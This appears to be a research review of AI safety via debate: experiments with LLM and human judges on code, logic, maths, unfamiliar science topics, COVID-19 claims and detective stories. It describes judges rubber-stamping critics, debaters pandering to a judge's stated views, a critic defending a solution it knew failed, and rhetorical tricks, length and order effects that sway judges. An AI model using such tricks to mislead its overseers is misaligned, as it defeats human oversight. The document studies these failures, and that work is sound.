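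### An input the judge can test

One of the programming problems asks for a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. Three nodes can form only two shapes. If the root has two children, the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. If the nodes form a chain, the sizes are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. For any n the total must satisfy

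2n − 1 ≤ s ≤ n(n + 1)/2

and the program should print "No" if s is outside this range. The Qwen proposer's program had the right upper limit but used n as the lower limit instead of 2n − 1.

When the Qwen judge read the solution alone, it tried the three examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, then approved it. In the debate, it tried n = 3 and s = 3.

1. The program asks whether s is below 3 or above 6. It is neither, so the program carries on.
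2. It gives the root two children and prints "Yes".
3. The sizes in that tree add up to 5, and no tree of three nodes has a total of 3. The program should have printed "No", so the solution is wrong.

A judge who could not have written the program can still follow these steps and check them without trusting either debater. The 2018 proposal was based on the hope that debates would reduce to steps a judge can check in this way.

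However, the counterexample came from the judge, not the critic. Elasky and colleagues say the critic's objection prompted the judge's test, but in the full transcript the critic agrees with the solution. It had listed n = 2, s = 2 among the inputs it had tried and wrongly marked it as passed. While preparing its first speech, the critic worked out that this input should fail, but it kept defending the solution because its instructions forbade it to change position. The judge found a similar failing input and pointed out the critic's error.

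Something similar happened in their grid puzzle example. The Opus critic objected to a wrong grid, then withdrew the objection and agreed with the proposer. The judge tested the withdrawn objection against the training examples and rejected the grid. In both debates, the critic's reasoning helped the judge more than its conclusion did.

In a third debate, between gpt-oss models, the critic did name a failing input. Given the input 0, the program printed 4 when the correct output was 1. The critic mistakenly said that it printed 0, but running the program on that input would still have exposed the fault. Instead, the judge incorrectly wrote that the program had a special case for zero and approved it with 99 per cent confidence.

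### Checking the critic or copying it

These examples show that a judge can use a critic's reasons, but the overall scores make it less clear how often it does. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic came within three points of the critic's own, as it would if the judge simply adopted the critic's verdict, even after writing out its own checks. In the June update, Elasky and colleagues say that the judge is likely "just rubber stamping", although its prompt told it to verify the solution for itself. That is hard to reconcile with the original paper's account of successful judges as verifiers.

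Two reruns of the larger Qwen pairing support the suspicion. In one, Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge with the 122B model that was debating. In the other, they removed the parts of the judge's prompt that told it to distrust the proposer and build its own test.

| Judge and prompt | Solution alone | Open consultancy | Full debate | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
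| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (could be chance) |

The debate score stays close to the critic's 0.86 in every row, but the judge's score without the critic changes. About half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse at working alone, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the better estimate. The prompt's instruction to find a counterexample seems to have led the judge to invent some. In one debate, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because it thought the program mishandled the start of a list. The previous line of code prevented that error.

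The judge's mistakes also show that it depends on the critic. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop must come from the difficulty of the questions, since questions that a strong critic gets wrong are probably hard for the judge too. The judge and critic also came from the same model family, so they may make the same mistakes.

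The gpt-oss judge doesn't fit the simplest version of either explanation. If it had copied its critic, its score should have fallen from 0.79 to about 0.73, but it stayed at 0.79. So this judge avoided some of its critic's errors, even though its transcripts showed the least checking.

If the judge's score stayed the same when it saw only the word "agree" or "disagree" from the critic, the critic's arguments would have added nothing to its vote. None of the four formats tests this. The five pairings also can't show whether both proposed conditions are necessary, because in both failures the critic had no real advantage and the judge stopped checking. A pairing of a much better critic with a judge that never checks would separate the two explanations. If debate still helped, the second condition would not be necessary.

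### Removing the rebuttals

The judge did just as well when it read only the solution and the critic's opening as when it read the full debate. In the three successful pairings, the two formats led to the same verdict on 94 to 99 per cent of problems. In the smallest Qwen pairing, the later speeches changed 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, with no overall benefit. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

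Part of the reason is that the critic's opening speech already responds to a particular solution, unlike the opening speeches of two debaters who write without seeing each other's case. The speeches after the critic's opening turned out to be unnecessary, and they weren't always good. One critic traced a correct program but left out a line that updated a counter, so it concluded that the program failed. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace.

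The shorter format is the obvious choice for labelling answers, since with the Opus models it cost about half as much per puzzle as a full debate. The result is less encouraging for the theory behind debate, which holds that a long exchange lets a weak judge settle questions it couldn't settle from a single critique. But these problems may not have needed a long exchange, because a single failing input is enough to refute a program. Elasky and colleagues point out that rebuttals might still be useful in training, which they didn't test.

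### Mathematics and unreliable answer keys

The June update added competition mathematics, with answers marked by their final result.

| Debaters / judge | Solution alone | With defence | With critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

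Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairings as successes because debate beat open consultancy, which brings their total to five successes out of eight. But on mathematics, every judge did worse with an unopposed defence than with the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, debate helped only the larger Qwen pairing. With gpt-oss, debate only undid the harm caused by the defence, and with the smallest judge it did not undo it. The code and logic results are stronger evidence because the successful pairings there beat both baselines.

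The original paper left out mathematics because a final answer can be right even when the reasoning isn't. In one pilot debate, the proposer claimed that a certain ratio was largest for a sequence that falls in equal steps. The critic accepted this claim without proof, though everything else depended on it, and the final number was still correct. In another pilot, the critic endorsed a wrong answer of 300 and called the check behind it exhaustive.

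Code has a version of this problem too, when the tests are wrong. In earlier experiments on the BigCodeBench benchmark, the false positive rate was 90 per cent with debate and 30 per cent when the judge read the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues traced the high rate with debate to the benchmark itself, where they found problems with 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the correct answer according to the test was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge's approval of them was scored as an error. Bad arguments and faulty tests can therefore have the same effect on the scores, and one has to read the transcripts to tell which is responsible.

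### Whether this is still debate

In a comment on the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a critic who may agree is not an adversary. The procedure sounded to him like "a scaffolded grader", a grading aid with extra steps. Scalable oversight has to work when a system is trying to get a false answer past its supervisor, and he thought experiments should test that case.

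Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that their debates are not adversarial. They chose the format because it allows a fair comparison with open consultancy, where the consultant isn't forced to lie either. They also plan to train models on both adversarial and cooperative debate. In their cooperative version, the proposer and critic would compete for reward when they disagree. When they agree, both would lose if they were wrong and receive nothing if they were right.

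That rule would discourage a critic from going along with a bad solution, but the objection still limits what the existing results can show, because these critics had little reason to deceive. They rejected correct grids in under 2 per cent of debates and correct programs in 3 to 11 per cent, mostly by mistake. A judge that isn't running the code can easily believe false objections to it, so a critic that gains from every rejection might learn to make many more. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic under that incentive in 2026.

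The same commenter questioned the choice of macro-F1. This measure can give a judge a higher score for approving and rejecting in more even numbers, even if the verdicts are random, and debate does make judges approve less often. Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges would score if they approved as often as the larger Qwen judge did on code. They would score 0.498 at the approval rate for debate and 0.487 at the rate for consultancy, a difference of about one point, while the observed difference was 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose, by 8 to 11 points in the three successful code and logic pairings and by 2.5 and 5 points in the two mathematics pairings that they count as successes.

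## Judges who start with a belief about the answer

People often have an opinion on a question before they hear it debated. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs, can then affect their verdict. The psychologists Deans-Browne and Singmann concluded that prior beliefs affect people's ratings of everyday arguments more than argument quality does. The entry *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one successful replication, with Deans-Browne as first author. If people judge AI debates this way, a debater could win by defending a falsehood that the judge already believes, as Irving and colleagues feared in 2018.

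### Ten unfamiliar topics

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, María Victoria Carro and colleagues asked judges for their answer before and after a debate. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. For each topic they wrote one true and one false general claim, then ten pairs of specific statements that fit those claims. They used the general claims to sort the judges, so that roughly half began with a true belief about the topic and half with a false one. The debates were about the specific statements.

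For the topic of supersonic aircraft, the false general claim was that nobody has built a reliable one. The debate was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false statement was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up after concluding that such flights weren't viable.

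Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the two statements over three turns of at most 100 words. Neither had information about what the judge believed. Each also had to argue in line with the matching general claim, so the debater with the false statement had to maintain that reliable supersonic aircraft didn't exist. Carro and colleagues added this rule because models inclined to be truthful might otherwise gradually start making the same claim in different words.

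The opening speeches show that a debater can argue badly for a true statement. The debater with the true statement said that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and that an American ban in 1973 had constrained a functioning market. But no airline was carrying passengers at supersonic speed in 1973. The opponent, writing at the same time, nearly identified this flaw by saying "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist", but based this on the false claim that the technology had failed. The false statement is also partly true, since the US government did fund a supersonic airliner until Congress cancelled it in 1971. The team wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no experts in the ten fields checked them.

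### What debate did for people

The study had 507 participants, recruited online, in five conditions, and each participant judged one question. The simplest comparison is between those who read a debate and those who questioned a single consultant assigned to defend either the true or the false statement.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
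| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests). Nineteen people corrected themselves and four were misled. In the consultancies, people became much more confident but no more accurate.

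The final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is less impressive than the gain, which looks large partly because this group started so low. With 92 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47 to 67 per cent, so it includes the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

These two groups also don't establish that debate beats consultancy. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of this for people. Fisher's exact test on the final answers gives p ≈ 0.29, and the difference of 9 points has an interval from about −6 to +24. Comparing how much each group changed favours debate more, with a difference of 19 points and p ≈ 0.03 before any correction for multiple tests. But the groups differed at the start, with 60 per cent of the consultancy group holding the true general belief, against 51 per cent of the debate group.

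People in two of the other conditions also read a debate and answered the question before discussing it with anyone. Across all 324 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. The interval for the final figure, 53 to 64 per cent, excludes chance, so debate did help people with these questions. The comparison with consultancy remains uncertain (p ≈ 0.1, whether one compares final answers or changes in accuracy), mainly because only 80 people had a consultant.

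People's starting beliefs still influenced their answers after debate. In the group of 92, those who began with the false general belief went from 20 to 44 per cent correct, while those who began with the true one went from 62 to 70 per cent. Neither change is significant on its own after correction.

In another condition, 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, almost the same as people who answered the question under debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction carries over to related questions, and it may. But the true difference between the two conditions could be as large as 13 to 15 percentage points in either direction, and 58.4 per cent was not significantly better than chance.

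Low confidence was a somewhat useful sign that a judge's verdict might be wrong. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts of people who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate, accuracy rose from 61 to 74 per cent, but this leaves many questions without a verdict.

### Eight model judges

The same debates went to eight models, first without any instructions about what to believe.

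| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

After debates, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly and only Gemma got significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 4 lost six points after debates, which could be chance, and eight after consultancies, which was just significant (p = 0.041).

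People improved more than the models, but seven of the eight models were still more accurate than people after the debate, most of them by a wide margin. The larger models probably knew the facts already. The study's title can therefore give the wrong idea about who judged better. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that people judged more accurately than models in debates about stories where neither could already know the answer.

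The small models also tended to favour whichever argument came first. Each debate went to the judge twice, once with the correct side's argument first and once with it second. Llama was right 83 per cent of the time when the correct side came first, which was better than it did unaided, and 42 per cent when it came second, which was far worse. For Gemma the figures were 68 and 27 per cent. This preference accounts for a large part of what looks like bad arguments defeating good ones. Carro and colleagues found no such preference when they tested Claude Sonnet 4 with beliefs assigned to it.

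To study false beliefs, the experimenters had to supply them, because the models mostly answer correctly on their own. They wrote one of the two general claims into the judge's standing instructions and told the judge to answer from that perspective, relying only on this belief and the debate. They also told it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

Debate moved GPT-5.2 further towards whichever belief it had been given, so its accuracy rose from 86 to 99 per cent with the true belief and fell from 17 to 6 per cent with the false one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose from 4 to 20 per cent. Across both beliefs, debate significantly improved the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50 to 60 per cent) and GPT-4o (from 54 to 61 per cent), but not that of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. In the small models, the team also tried invented personalities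 and direct changes to internal activations. Debate didn't significantly improve accuracy under any of these methods.

It's hard to tell what such results show about belief. A model that keeps giving the wrong answer may be failing to respond to good arguments, or it may be playing its assigned role. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions conflict, so models may differ partly in how they follow instructions.

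### Why people gained more

One plausible explanation, from Carro and colleagues, is that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their human judges knew little about the topics. The models started with most of the facts, so they had little to gain, and new information might not correct the false belief that some of them were given. This explanation fits the experiments with hidden stories, where debate helped model judges too. It doesn't explain why a model that knows the answer should lose accuracy, or why GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, which both started at 85 per cent, moved in opposite directions.

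Carro and colleagues also consider the gap in ability between judge and debaters as an explanation. Debate may work best when this gap is moderate, which fits the 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 might be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and the small models too weak to assess its arguments. But human judges benefited from debate even though the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest. Nobody varied the gap while keeping everything else the same, and Carro and colleagues call the interpretation tentative.

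A third possibility is that models' training hasn't prepared them to judge debates, as Kenton and colleagues suspected of their own judges. People, by contrast, have a lifetime of practice at hearing two sides of a dispute. One would expect an unprepared judge to make errors like those of the small models, which were strongly affected by the order of the arguments.

These explanations can all be partly true. An experiment on facts that emerged after the models' training would help separate them, because the models would know as little as the people. If the models still failed to gain from debate, lack of knowledge would not be the explanation.

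### Juries

If one judge holds a false belief, other judges might correct it. Researchers have proposed diverse juries as a defence against judge hacking, where debaters win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. Carro and colleagues compared juries that vote to juries whose members talk to each other.

For people, they simulated voting by sorting answers into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence gave 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. Both gains are significant (p = 0.028). Most of the final accuracy is what simple arithmetic predicts. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, then

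probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.586, the accuracy of all 324 readers, the majority of three is right 62.8 per cent of the time. But if each of the three is right only 44 per cent of the time, as people with a false starting belief were, the majority is right about 41 per cent of the time, so voting slightly lowers accuracy.

Discussing the debate, whether with each other or with models, did not significantly change people's accuracy. In chat rooms of two to four judges, accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the conversation and 62.2 per cent after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the debate with two models, accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent.

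The model juries had three or seven members, who were assigned true or false beliefs so that one side had a majority of one. Some juries consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others combined five models that were assigned different demographic profiles.

| Jury | Right after debate | Right after discussion | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, free to disagree | 50.5% | 50.0% | 1.0 |
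| Three copies, told to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% | 0.022 |
| Seven copies, free to disagree | 50.9% | 48.1% | 0.13 |
| Three mixed judges, free to disagree | 59.5% | 63.1% | 0.10 |
| Seven mixed judges, free to disagree | 58.3% | 64.3% | 0.006 |

Three copies that voted without talking were right 53.8 per cent of the time, or 55.3 per cent when votes were weighted by confidence. Neither figure was significantly better than the same groups' majorities before the debate. Both kinds of voting were significantly more accurate than discussion with forced agreement, but only weighted voting was significantly more accurate than free discussion.

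Accuracy fell by 4.9 points when juries were forced to agree, but the harm may be smaller than that. Carro and colleagues counted every jury that failed to agree as wrong, and these made up 4.1 per cent of the total. It might be better to treat a failure to agree as a reason to seek another opinion.

Mixed juries of seven judges gained 8.9 points more from discussion than juries of seven copies did (p < 0.001), but the corresponding 4.1-point difference for three judges is not significant. The cause of the advantage is unclear because the mixed juries varied both the models and the profiles, and were more accurate before the debate began. Judges with a false belief also stuck to it least in the mixed juries, so the apparent benefit of diversity may partly come from models that dropped the assigned belief and gave the other judges accurate information.

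In juries of three copies of a model, jurors who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for jurors in the majority. When the jurors were required to agree, the figures were 54 and 5 per cent. Both differences are clearly significant, and models that solve problems together show a similar pull towards the majority.

Carro and colleagues put more emphasis on which judges changed their minds. In juries of three copies of a model, lone judges with the true belief abandoned it in 25.8 per cent of cases, while lone judges with the false belief adopted the true one in 17.7 per cent. Among seven copies, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent. The difference among three copies isn't significant (p = 0.55 after correction, and 0.14 before it). Mixed juries of seven showed a significant reversal of the pattern, with 11.1 per cent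 of minority judges abandoning the truth and 27.8 per cent adopting it. If the pattern among copies is real, it may mean that the false arguments were more persuasive, which would count against the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute. But the judges may instead have held on more firmly to the false belief they were assigned.

### Stronger beliefs about COVID-19

The ten topics were chosen to be unfamiliar, so most people had little attachment to their first answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested a subject people feel strongly about, COVID-19. They surveyed 650 Americans and picked 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. The judges assessed claims such as "talking can leave droplets in the air for eight to 14 minutes". GPT-4o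 made the arguments and could cite both reliable and misleading web sources, and the judges could ask questions.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancies. Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy is statistically significant, as is its 15-point lead among judges with mainstream views. Among sceptics, the lead was under five points and could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was not significant either (p = 0.13), so the data don't establish that debate helps one group more than the other.

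Debate's apparent advantage over consultancy here, which the study of unfamiliar topics couldn't show, comes from a flawed comparison. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. The seven-point rise within the debates doesn't depend on this comparison, so it is the more reliable result.

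The judges' general views also had little to do with their initial answers. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64 per cent of the time and sceptics 62 per cent. A sceptic about vaccines needn't have a firm opinion about droplets. The experiment shows that debate can work with judges who distrust the scientific consensus, but it is a weaker test of whether debate can change a firm belief about the claim being debated.

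The consultancies give some evidence that true claims are easier to argue for, even without an opponent. When a consultant with the correct answer faced a judge who disagreed, it persuaded the judge in 75 per cent of 83 cases. When a consultant with the wrong answer faced a judge who had been right, it still persuaded the judge in 51 per cent of 140 cases.

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge debates in the role of their human judges, using those judges' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. It judged 78.5 per cent of debates correctly with these profiles and 69.8 per cent without them. Even Qwen2.5 7B, which lost accuracy on the unfamiliar topics, reached 70.7 per cent with debate, 19 points higher than with consultancy. That lead is weak evidence by itself because the model's accuracy with consultancy was so low.

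The study also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer again lowered accuracy sharply, and debates lowered it less. About 80 per cent of the climate claims were true, so a judge could have reached that accuracy by approving every one.

### Debaters who know what the judge believes

A debater that knows the judge's beliefs could appeal to them. In the debates on COVID-19 claims where accuracy was 78.5 per cent, the debaters had the judge's profile. Without it, accuracy was almost the same, at 77.3 per cent, so the profile did no visible harm. Its effects may have cancelled out because both debaters had it.

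The risk is greater if debaters can choose their side. An earlier study by Carro's group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), used subjective questions and first recorded which position each debating model endorsed. When the models could choose which position to argue, they tended to pick the one that suited the judge's stated persona over the one they had endorsed. If both debaters did this, the judge would hear no case against its own opinion.

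The same study found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. In direct comparisons, however, raters gave higher quality ratings to the arguments models made against their own beliefs, especially for clarity and relevance. The questions were subjective, so nobody can say which side should have won.

### Growing surer of a wrong answer

The judge's belief may also come from the AI being supervised. Someone who checks an AI's answer has usually seen that answer, and often knows that the AI is right most of the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this situation in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), using simpler methods than a full debate.

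Their main experiment had 106 freelancers work through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants gave initial probabilities, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and revised their probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final judgment. Half of them also got six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Everyone knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75 per cent of the questions.

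After this research, participants were right 74 per cent of the time without the suggestions and 73 per cent with them. They would have done as well by copying GPT-4. On the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, they became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after doing their research. One participant who found no evidence against a wrong answer wrote: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

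Some of this is reasonable, because an answer becomes more likely to be right when a search had a fair chance of exposing an error and found none. The mistake is overestimating that chance. Experts thought only 39 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions on these questions would lead a layperson towards the right answer, and many would have taken too long to follow up. Participants also had some sense of the errors, as their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right.

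In a smaller pilot experiment that came closer to debate, 192 people answered hard questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, and half of them also read one argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others and 75 per cent for the model alone. Reading the arguments at best made people as accurate as the model they were supposed to check. Recchia and colleagues stress that their results are little evidence about stronger protocols, such as debates over several turns.

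They do recommend open consultancy as a harder baseline, and knew of no published experiment in which people supervising a leading model had beaten that baseline. The study of unfamiliar topics didn't test it, since its consultants had to defend the false statement about half the time. Gemini 3 Flash answered 93 per cent of those questions correctly without help, and Claude Opus 4.5 would probably have done about as well. If so, a person who asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the answer and believed it would have been far more accurate than the people who read its debates, but would have had no protection if the model had lied.

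## Detective debates rewritten with misleading rhetoric

A judge with no prior opinion can still go wrong if one side presents its case more impressively. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* by rewriting one side of a debate, which was not always the side defending the truth, to use a rhetorical trick. This comes close to changing the rhetoric while keeping the support for each side fixed.

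### Four mysteries and 68 debates

Liu and colleagues took four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, Fiona Duncan steals a diamond necklace during a party, and her pointed heels leave deep marks in the carpet. For each story, they chose a rival, the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious. In the necklace story, this is Colonel Barrow, who wears a baggy suit with large pockets. One debater accuses the culprit and the other the rival.

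Each debate has six speeches. First, each side retells the story, choosing facts that support its case but not accusing anyone. Then each side argues that its suspect is guilty, and finally each rebuts the other's accusation. The debaters may not invent facts.

Each story has one plain debate. Liu and colleagues made the other versions by rewriting one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four interventions. They left the openings and all of the other side's speeches unchanged.

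4 stories × (1 plain debate + 4 interventions × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68 debates

| Intervention | What the rewritten side does | Shift towards that side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Makes one early fact the point of reference and returns to it after answering the opponent | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Uses one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a straw man | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
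| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Adds a second relevant reason, with its own facts | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The four interventions don't all test the same thing. Jargon changes only the rhetoric, but a fallacy also weakens the support for a claim, and the longer speeches strengthen that support by adding a relevant reason. A judge who moves towards the side with two reasons instead of one may be weighing the evidence properly.

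Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online to each read one debate without seeing the story. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the side that accused the real culprit. The analysis covers 369 of them, because the other 31 failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast.

### From a coefficient to percentage points

Call the first speaker Side A, and let P(A) be the probability that a judge chooses it. X is 1 if Side A uses the trick, −1 if Side B uses it, and 0 in a plain debate. Liu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

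log(P(A) / (1 − P(A))) = α + βX

They estimated α at 0.448 and β at 0.366. These numbers are on the scale of log-odds, and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns them back into probabilities:

1. With the trick on Side A, P(A) = σ(0.448 + 0.366) = σ(0.814) ≈ 69.3 per cent.
2. With the trick on Side B, P(A) = σ(0.448 − 0.366) = σ(0.082) ≈ 52.0 per cent.
3. Moving the trick from B to A therefore raises A's chances by about 17 points. Half of that, 8.6 points, is the average shift towards whichever side uses the trick.

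The 95 per cent interval for this shift runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points (p = 0.002). None of the four interventions had a significant effect by itself, since only about 75 people saw each one. There was also no detectable difference between the four.

Halving the 17 points assumes that a trick helps both sides equally, and the raw results don't fit this very well. People chose Side A in 70.8 per cent of plain debates, 66.9 per cent of those where A used the trick, and 49.7 per cent of those where B did. Compared with plain debates, the tricks helped only Side B. This may be chance, because only 72 people read a plain debate. The study gives stronger evidence that it matters which side uses the trick than it does about how much a trick gains over plain speech.

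Misleading rhetoric helped both true and false accusations, so it hardly affected overall accuracy. Judging from the published counts, people chose the culprit about 60 per cent of the time when the side making the true accusation used it, and about 43 per cent when the other side did.

Even in the plain debates, people were right only 37 times out of 72, no better than guessing. Judges did far better in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, but those debaters could search the whole story for the best evidence. Liu and colleagues fixed each side's facts in advance and chose a rival who had already fooled many readers. Their result therefore shows that rhetoric can sway a judge who has little else to base a decision on, but it may matter less when the evidence is clear.

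### The few judges who noticed

After giving their verdicts, people said which side had seemed more biased in its presentation or reasoning. Of the 297 who had read a rewritten debate, 88 correctly named the rewritten side. They had voted for that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else (p = 0.014). Noticing the misleading rhetoric may have protected them, but people may also call a side biased because they have just voted against it. These 88 people were no more accurate about the culprit than the others. People reported bias almost as often in plain debates (49 per cent) as in rewritten ones (55 per cent).

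Of the 196 participants who read a rewritten debate and explained their verdicts in writing, only eight relied mainly on an inconsistency in someone's account. Two of those eight sided with the debater using the trick, compared with 119 of the other 188. The difference is large, but with so few people it could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.06).

All eight judges had also judged the same story, in which a mother says that her missing son left his lunch on the kitchen counter, but the lunch is in his school locker. Anyone who notices this has nearly solved the case, so we can't tell whether these judges were good at resisting rhetoric or had just noticed the contradiction.

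Physical evidence had a similar role in the necklace story. Of the 34 people who mainly relied on it, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of those who were wrong had focused on the colonel's pockets. One wrote that the side accusing him, which was using the length intervention, "presents a more persuasive argument because it highlights the colonel's baggy suit". Across all four stories, however, people who relied on physical evidence chose the side using an intervention as often as everyone else did.

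### An opponent that never replies

Liu and colleagues tested each rewritten debate on six model judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the side with the trick and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore apply to tricks that had already swayed at least one model, and a random piece of jargon would probably have a smaller effect. The result is still relevant to AI safety, because training would also select whatever wins debates.

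A more serious limitation is that the opponent can't respond to the trick. Its speeches are the same, word for word, whether or not the other side uses one. Even its rebuttal responds to a fixed summary of the accusation, not to the speech that the judge reads. For example, if one side claims that the thief must be either Fiona or the colonel, and that it can't be Fiona, a real opponent could point out that there were other guests.

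The case for debate depends on opponents pointing out misleading arguments. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* were told to point out flaws in each other's arguments and answer criticism over three rounds. Liu and colleagues show that people often fail to see through a trick when nobody points it out. That finding is narrower than the claim in their title that debate "is compromised".

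A reply might not help much, though. Rebuttals made no detectable difference to the human judges in the 2022 reading experiments and little difference to the models that judged code.

An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning judges to two versions of each rewritten debate. In the first version the opponent's speeches would stay fixed, and in the second the opponent would read the rewritten speeches before replying. The format would need an extra speech, because Side B currently speaks last, so nobody can answer a trick in its rebuttal. If live replies counter the tricks, the 8.6-point shift should shrink in the second version. A third version, with the trick but no opponent, would show how much an opponent's fixed speeches protect judges.

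This would take many more judges. Based on the width of the published interval, about 500 judges per version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change if replies removed the whole effect. If replies halved the effect, the same chance of detection would require about 2,000 per version.

### Length, order and tone in model judges

Model judges also respond to things irrelevant to who is right. Most of the evidence comes from judges comparing two independent answers to a question, not two sides of a debate.

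*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of model judges in several languages, looked at pairs of answers that people had rated as equally good. When the judge preferred one of them, it chose the longer one 68.7 per cent of the time. A debater in training could learn to exploit this preference by padding its speeches.

Newer judges may have the opposite preference. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five 2026 models penalised it, some heavily enough to reject the better answer.

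Lukassen and colleagues also swapped the order of the two answers and counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that change when the same prompt is repeated. These extra changes made up 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two older judges, and at most 6% for the newer ones.

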